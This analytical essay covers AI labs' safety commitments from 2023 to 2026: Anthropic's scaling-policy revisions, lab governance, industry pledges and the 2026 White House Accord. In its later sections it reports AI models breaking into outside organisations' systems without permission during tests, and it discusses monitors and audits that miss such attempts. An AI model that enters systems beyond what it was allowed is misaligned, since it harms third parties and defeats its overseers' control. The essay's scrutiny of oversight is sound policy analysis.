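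The researchers' earlier posts are some evidence in OpenAI's favor. On 10 September Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both still had their jobs three weeks later, so the company evidently tolerated a good deal of public criticism. It has been stricter about leaks. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

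Outsiders can't tell who is right about the three dismissals. Even if the researchers did break a rule, dismissing them could make OpenAI's promises less credible, because outside monitors depend on employees who dare to talk to them. In the earlier example of a $60 million forfeit, the lab does better by keeping its promise only if the chance of getting caught is above 83 percent. If nervous employees say less and that chance falls from 90 to 70 percent, the lab gains by breaking its promise, even though the contract hasn't changed.

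### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this promise as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

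The policy had some of the effects Anthropic wanted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, which supports Amodei's claim that rivals copy good practices. In May 2025 Anthropic first switched on its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes software that screens conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company's evidence about the danger was ambiguous, so it chose the stricter level as a precaution.

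It also kept changing the policy.

| Date | Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full assessments after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three, and fewer tests fixed in advance |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New thresholds, but no more promise to define each level's tests by the time models reached the level below |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
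| February 2026 | 3.0 | No more promise to pause whatever rivals do, but regular risk reports and some outside review |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Four more revisions |

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the 2024 and 2025 changes. It said that assessing models every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their tests. It also argued that stolen models played little part in the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, so a few rogue employees posed little risk. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic would have found most of the rules it loosened inconvenient. It relaxed the rule on insiders in the same month that it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard.

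### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 lists in separate columns what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help a team of experts create a new biological weapon, the company promises to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise governments on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry go further, with each developer making a strong case that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or get round its safeguards. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when discussing these industry recommendations, so the difference between the columns roughly shows what the company considers necessary but won't promise.

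Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by its uncertainty about how much risk its models pose. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company may also be unable to implement some later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

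Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one lab paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. It could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that any lab could meet them, but it chose to admit the problem.

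A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for admitting this in advance. But it argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making future trust harder among labs and between labs and governments. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the policy was always open to revision, and that Anthropic warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

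Both points in Anthropic's defence are fair, but they leave much of the criticism unanswered. Somebody who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the promise to pause can't undo that decision. A promise that a company can drop when rivals don't match it was always conditional, yet the 2023 rules read as if it were unconditional. The old policy did make Anthropic build better safeguards while the burden was manageable, but the company gave up the promise to pause before it ever had to act on it.

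### Why the labs make conditional promises

The racing models predict promises of this kind. In the two-lab example where a catastrophe lowers each lab's payoff by 100, each lab does best by matching its rival. A promise to be careful as long as the rival is careful is therefore credible, because it commits a lab only to what it would want to do anyway. But two labs that are already going fast can continue indefinitely without breaking the promise, and each then gets 12.5 instead of the 42.5 it would get if both were careful.

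Version 3.0 contains a set of these promises. All but one apply to "highly capable" models, the policy's term for models that could greatly speed up research in sensitive fields. The promise to copy better safeguards is more general.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
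| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

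The last row covers the cases outside the other three, which is the situation in the racing models. Anthropic has promised to wait when it would lose little by waiting, because no competitor is close or because all the others are being careful too.

Anthropic's rule requires it to wait only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. If it thought this was 70 percent likely, it could still go ahead. It would have to wait under a rule that required strong evidence of carelessness before it could go ahead. Labs keep much of their safety work secret, so strong evidence either way will be rare, which favours going ahead under the actual rule. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself.

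More competitors make the condition harder to satisfy. If a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all four will be careful is only 66 percent. For the lab to reach the 81 percent confidence that made care worthwhile in the two-lab example, each rival would need about a 95 percent chance of being careful.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier AI development, on the condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reported that many people thought this condition nearly impossible to meet soon. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. The AI critic Gary Marcus said the talk of slowing down struck him as "pre-IPO marketing", meaning promotion before a company first sells shares to the public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on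 AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would sideline its competitors.

These accusations are hard to prove or refute, because an insincere lab can offer a conditional pause as easily as a sincere one if it expects the condition never to be met. A lab would give up more by letting rivals or a regulator check how fast it is developing AI, so doing this would be stronger evidence of sincerity. It would also help meet the condition for a pause.

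### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The February version sets it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had by mid-July were already past the threshold.

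Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it also had to tell investors whether it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording of Anthropic's stock-market filings changed. In one version, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next, on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

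Under the original promise, a lab that reached a threshold without the matching safeguards would have had to stop. The February 2026 text asks for much less. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to

- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers,
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble,
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings,
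- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and
- publish the results in risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

Nothing on this list stops Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The column for the industry contains a far more demanding standard, which Anthropic recommends but does not promise to meet. Under that standard, a developer would have to make a strong case that nobody, including state-backed hackers and its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own.

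Anthropic would have to delay only in the first two situations in the table of conditional promises. It would struggle to show that it is far ahead, because OpenAI is pursuing the same kind of automated research and, according to Daily Sabah, both companies release new models every four to six weeks. It would struggle even more to show that all its competitors are safe. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains these conditional promises in their own appendix.

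The policy requires outside review of a risk report that is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. It defines that term by what a particular model can do, but Anthropic based its November statement on future models, so the company could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic had already let METR review its August report and separately measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, promised a report within weeks on where the company stands under its policy, along with new safety and security measures (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

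To its credit, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold earlier than its measurements of current models required. But the announcement also had less serious consequences than it would have had under the 2023 rules. If meeting a threshold means halting work worth billions, a lab has a strong motive to find that it hasn't quite met it. Meeting a threshold is easier to admit when it leads mainly to more research and reporting, so the weaker consequences may have made the lab's answer more honest.

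### When the companies paid to keep their word

Anthropic's most expensive known refusal was over its usage rules, not its scaling policy. The rules bar customers from using its Claude models for mass surveillance or to develop weapons that need no human oversight. The Pentagon objected, and Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, on 24 February 2026, the day the looser scaling policy took effect (The Greek Courier (2026)). Anthropic didn't give way. Hegseth then sanctioned it under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

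By refusing, Anthropic protected people who were not its customers, against the wishes of a very large customer. This counts against the view that labs never accept losses to protect outsiders. The sanctions did not cripple the company. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Nobody knows how much more it would have earned from the Pentagon, or how many customers and recruits it won by refusing.

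Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, off the open market. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could repair their software first, and later extended the programme to about 150 more. Anthropic lost sales for a time, but a company loses the fewest sales by holding back a model when no rival sells one as good, since customers can't buy the equivalent elsewhere. By November, Anthropic was selling Mythos 5.2.

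OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 in the autumn of 2026 after judging it unreliable because it frequently ignored instructions. It released GPT-6.1 Sol instead, at a fifth of Astra's price. The cancellation wasted whatever OpenAI had spent on Astra and probably delayed some income. However, a model that ignores instructions annoys paying customers, so even a lab that cared only about profit might have cancelled it.

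Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best example of the company keeping a promise under its scaling policy, and the company says it did so "at reasonable costs". None of these cases required either lab to let a rival overtake it in research, though the original promise to pause might have.

### Can a company's structure bind it?

Because managers can rewrite their own policies, both companies also gave power to people who are supposed to put the mission above profit.

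Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). This legal form makes it hard for shareholders to sue directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to make directors do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to weigh these interests, so other people whom the company endangers can't.

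OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. In November 2023 that board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board formally had complete control, but using it would have left the company with almost no staff. The board gave in, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety left.

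OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. It had once capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in, but they now hold ordinary shares with no such cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can block decisions about safety and security. OpenAI also dropped "safely" from its mission statement.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), thinks the missing word matters little because state attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. A bigger weakness is the overlap between the Foundation and the company it oversees. The Foundation has put all but one of its directors on the company's board, according to a summary of Fried's research for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate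 Governance, and Fried says Altman selected the current board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more separate from the company. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic's outside lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023), described a plan to give the Trust this majority gradually. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026. That was seven weeks after Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its scaling policy.

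| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
| Say over safety decisions | Its committee can block them | Its approval is necessary when Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead |
| Say over the safety framework | Through the same committee | The board must consult it about changes |
| Who can override it | No shareholder | Founders and employees acting together |

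Approving certain risk reports could become the Trust's most important power. If Anthropic admits that AI poses a high risk but argues that stopping alone wouldn't help, its chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Trust. In other cases, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve a risk report themselves.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that people appointed to guard a company's mission can defeat that purpose if they have too much power. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave that company the rights permanently and later spun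 off its ice cream business. The directors got the opposite of what they wanted, and Fried sees the same pattern in the attempt to remove Altman.

Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust, which discourages the trustees from overreaching. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, treats the same feature as a defect, since Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. Both descriptions are accurate, because the power to abolish the Trust makes it more likely to survive small disagreements but also more likely to give way in a large one, such as a dispute over a pause that would cost investors a lot of money. Only three companies have tried guardians of this kind, so there is little experience to draw on, and Anthropic's trustees have not yet faced a public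 test.

### What selling shares to the public changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. New shareholders can't take control, because a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees get special votes for this almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so they personally gain less from a higher share price, though the charities would still benefit. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' controlling share disappears (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The Trust would then matter much more, but Mowshowitz expects that to happen well after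 the most dangerous period.

The pressure from the stock market will mostly be indirect. If a company is worth $2 trillion, a 10 percent fall in its share price costs its owners, including many employees, $200 billion. A long fall would also make it harder to recruit people by offering them shares and to raise money for more chips.

Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The company has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The payments due in those 12 months average about $190 million a day, slightly more than its daily revenue in the third quarter.

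For now, the listing makes it easier for Anthropic to afford a pause in work on new models. The listing and a private sale of shares added roughly $105 billion to the about $132 billion it already had. The total is more than three times the payments due within a year, and the company could keep selling its existing models during a pause. A six-month pause would probably not bankrupt it. A pause two or three years from now could be far more dangerous if its obligations keep growing on the assumption that better models will bring in much more revenue.

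A stock market listing also makes misleading statements riskier for a company, because investors can sue over them. That may be why Anthropic revised its wording about the threshold within days. Vague promises carry less legal risk, since American courts often treat them as talk that no reasonable investor relies on. On the first day of trading, Amodei made a sweeping promise that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. He added that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

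Taken literally, this promise goes further than the company's written policy, because it does not depend on what rivals do. But it includes no threshold, date or test of what counts as confidence. The filing that investors had just read describes AI that helps build better AI as central to the business, and Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without such AI. The shares opened at $111.50, a third above the price Anthropic had set. Buyers may have admired the promise or assumed it would never cost them much.

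OpenAI expects to follow in 2027. If investors object to the Foundation's powers, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to relax the October 2025 agreement.

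## Joint industry pledges from 2023 to the White House Accord of 2026

If a lab will be careful only when its rivals are, it can try to get them to sign a joint pledge. In the two-lab example where each lab loses 100 in a catastrophe, both gain if a pledge gets them to be careful instead of racing. But each has to believe the other will keep its word. AI companies have signed three large joint pledges since 2023, and none of the pledges put a common body in charge of checking compliance. Two other industries tried joint self-regulation much earlier, one without inspectors and one with them.

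### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members accepted a set of principles and about 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, accidents and transport. They reported on their own progress, and in the early years the association neither required outside inspections nor expelled anyone for falling behind.

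King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belong to an association, so King and Lenox had figures for more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and measured each plant's emissions against an estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved on this measure.

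Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. The firms that joined also tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. Emissions were falling across the industry, so the programme would have looked like a success without the comparison group. If members cut emissions by 30 percent and non-members by 35 percent, for example, the association could truthfully advertise the 30 percent cut. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a careless firm can join to improve its reputation without changing its behaviour.

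Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in two 2013 papers, extended the data to 2001 and corrected for firms choosing whether to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent but cut its accidents by about 69 percent. Externality theory would predict something like this split, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. A joint programme may help companies achieve the kind of safety they already wanted but do little to protect anyone else.

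After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded a much stricter industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other operators inspects each plant, and INPO grades it. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting.

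Insurers and a regulator also back INPO. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Because a careful operator would help pay for a careless one's accident, it has good reason to want the other plant inspected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a reactor down.

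INPO has needed that regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how badly management had failed, and the top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO was only partly responsible, because the commission tightened its rules over the same period and every shutdown costs an operator money. INPO and the commission also both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

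### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to test their systems before release with some help from independent experts, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later.

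Some of the commitments had large gaps. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies promised to test their models for dangers but did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could find a serious problem and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) asked the original signatories what they had done. It rated their testing as good but said their information sharing needed more work. Four signatories had founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for exchanging safety practices, which Amazon and Meta later joined. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the answers, said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway. King and Lenox could answer that question for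 the chemical industry because they had comparable figures for companies that never joined its program. No law has produced an equivalent record for AI, and nearly all the leading American labs signed, which leaves few to compare them with.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the companies in the most detail, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into specific items and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had done them. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, the eight from September 2023 averaged about 45 percent, and Apple scored 13 percent.

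The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its weights. One that spent $500 million on security and published nothing would get the same zero as one that spent nothing. The scores therefore can't show whether the weights are safe, only that outsiders still had no way to tell in 2025, two years after the first companies promised to protect their weights.

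Public evidence can also make a company look better than it should. OpenAI came first in this scoring, with 83 percent, although, as Fortune reported, it never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The scoring rightly left out that pledge because it wasn't one of the eight, so the 83 percent doesn't measure how well OpenAI keeps its word in general.

### The Seoul commitments and the late documents

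In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it will stay below them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

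That gave outsiders a document to look for and a date to look for it. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Three of the best-known signatories fell short in different ways:

- xAI put out a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August 2025, about six weeks after it released Grok 4.
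- Google published its framework on time. But it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and released the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the early version experimental.
- Meta also published its framework on time. In July 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a rush to superintelligence, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Meta and xAI were among the four other companies it assessed.

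A company can publish its framework on time and still put very little in it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company quantified how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none specified which capabilities would make it pause development. Without that second specification, the most important promise made at Seoul, to stop when the risk is too high, has no defined point at which it applies.

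Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52 percent by adopting the best practice that any of the 12 already had on each criterion. If the companies were in a race to the top, copying one another's good practices, their scores would be close to 52 percent, but the best score was 17 points lower. Some copying had clearly happened, since few of these frameworks existed before 2024, but the companies had copied the idea of having a framework more than its contents.

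SaferAI, the French nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues work, rated five of the leading companies in July 2025. For the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts considers what companies do as well as what they write. These are the grades from the December 2025 edition.

| Company | Framework score (SaferAI, July 2025) | AI Safety Index (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
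| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |

Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind for its framework but a full grade below it on the Index. Google had tested for dangers and reported the results, which the Index weights more heavily than a well-written framework. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The institute's views on superintelligence may well make its panel stricter on that subject, though SaferAI used different criteria and also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above the rest.

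All of these scores can miss work that a company keeps private. The institute sends companies a questionnaire to fill some of the gaps, but a company may decline to answer. A low score may therefore reflect either carelessness or secrecy, and the difference matters to a customer deciding which company to trust.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Hugging Face was a third party, harmed by a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the job of establishing what had happened fell to the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

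Other companies then reported incidents of their own. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. Common Dreams (2026) adds Google to the list and cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them. That number does not measure how many of the incidents were serious.

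PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the organisations the models broke into never noticed. They were worse off than Pigou's neighbours, who could see the smoke. A victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't complain or sue, so the company that caused it decides whether anyone finds out. The labs deserve some credit for disclosing cases nobody else had detected, but outsiders can't count the cases a lab has missed or kept quiet about.

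*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that nearly all the incidents were discovered after the fact, and that by the companies' own accounts their early-warning systems had failed. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began breaking into outside systems.

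Organisations outside the AI industry were also paying to protect themselves. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend against attacks that use AI, PYMNTS reports. Whatever the banks spend on this is a cost of frontier AI that the labs will not pay.

The government had begun to respond before the accord. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from smaller companies. If the public can't read the rulebook, it is hard for outsiders to check whether a company has followed it.

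### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the signing, but their companies did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

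The text fits on one page. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not break into technical systems.
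2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They added that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

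National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the arrangement to the way banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies combine management controls, internal checks, independent testing and board oversight. It calls outside auditing the most interesting part, because management should not be the only judge of its own controls. Board oversight, the fourth layer, could matter too. If a committee at OpenAI had received the internal warnings about break-ins, it would have found it harder to claim afterwards that it hadn't known.

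The accord does not make the companies police one another, although Trump told reporters that they were "really going to be policing each other". INPO sends one operator's engineers into another operator's nuclear plant, whereas every layer of the accord is either internal to a single company or bought by it. The only exception is the regular meetings, where rivals discuss standards but do not inspect one another.

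Some accounts of the accord also describe outside experts working more closely with the companies than the signed text requires. Sanger writes that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, also spoke of an evaluator inside the companies. The signed text only requires a company to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, who could work from an office elsewhere and visit twice a year.

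### Who is responsible for harm to strangers?

The accord starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". "Responsible" can mean either that the company is in charge of safety or that it has to answer for any damage, and only the second meaning addresses harm to third parties.

Suppose a lab could spend $20 million on containing its tests better, which would prevent break-ins by its models that cost other organisations $50 million and cost the lab $5 million in embarrassment. If the lab is in charge of containment but doesn't have to pay the victims, it would save only $5 million by spending $20 million, so it doesn't buy the containment. Having to pay them would raise the saving to $55 million, and the lab would buy it. The accord doesn't oblige a company to compensate anybody, or even to tell an organisation that one of the company's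 models has broken in.

The signatories also wrote that they should develop the technology in a way that builds trust with customers and the public. Mehta thinks the desire for trust is the companies' biggest incentive, because people will use AI more if they believe it is safe. This incentive is real and explains why six fierce competitors signed the same document, but it rewards a company for appearing safe. An unnoticed break-in doesn't reduce anyone's trust, so the incentive is weakest in some of the cases that matter most to outsiders.

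The premise also implies that each company can handle safety separately. That is nearly true of a bad answer to a customer but not of a catastrophe, because a single careless lab outside the accord could account for most of the total risk, as in the earlier example with five labs. All six signatories of the accord are American, whereas the Seoul signatories included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

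### What the accord leaves out

Compared with its two predecessors, the accord is stronger on checking and weaker on almost everything else.

| | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| What companies publish | Reports on what their models can and can't do | A safety framework | Nothing |
| Role of outsiders | Help to test models before release | Companies explain it, "if at all" | Assess whether the company's controls work |
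| When to hold back a model | No rule | When risk stays above the company's own threshold | No rule |

The accord's most serious omission is a rule for holding back a model. At Seoul, the companies agreed in principle that some models should never reach the public, although few of them defined the threshold. The accord requires the board committee to make sure that the company fixes problems, but it does not cover problems that nobody knows how to fix.

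The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a lab designs a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to get into outside systems, and the monitor does catch half. An auditor could truthfully approve it, even though 5,000 of every 10,000 attempts would go undetected.

The accord also does not name any auditors or describe what would qualify or disqualify one. National Law Review notes that it also lacks standards of independence, test methods, reporting requirements and any role for the government in approving auditors. Business Standard notes that there is no common auditor. The companies can therefore shop around for a lenient auditor, as software makers could under the Common Criteria. If each auditor has a 30 percent chance of approving a lab's weak controls,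 and auditors judge independently, a lab that can sound out three and hire the most lenient has about a 66 percent chance of approval.

The accord does not require the audits to be published, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. It also had no deadlines when it was signed, so a company that hired its first auditor in 2030 could have said it was keeping its promise.

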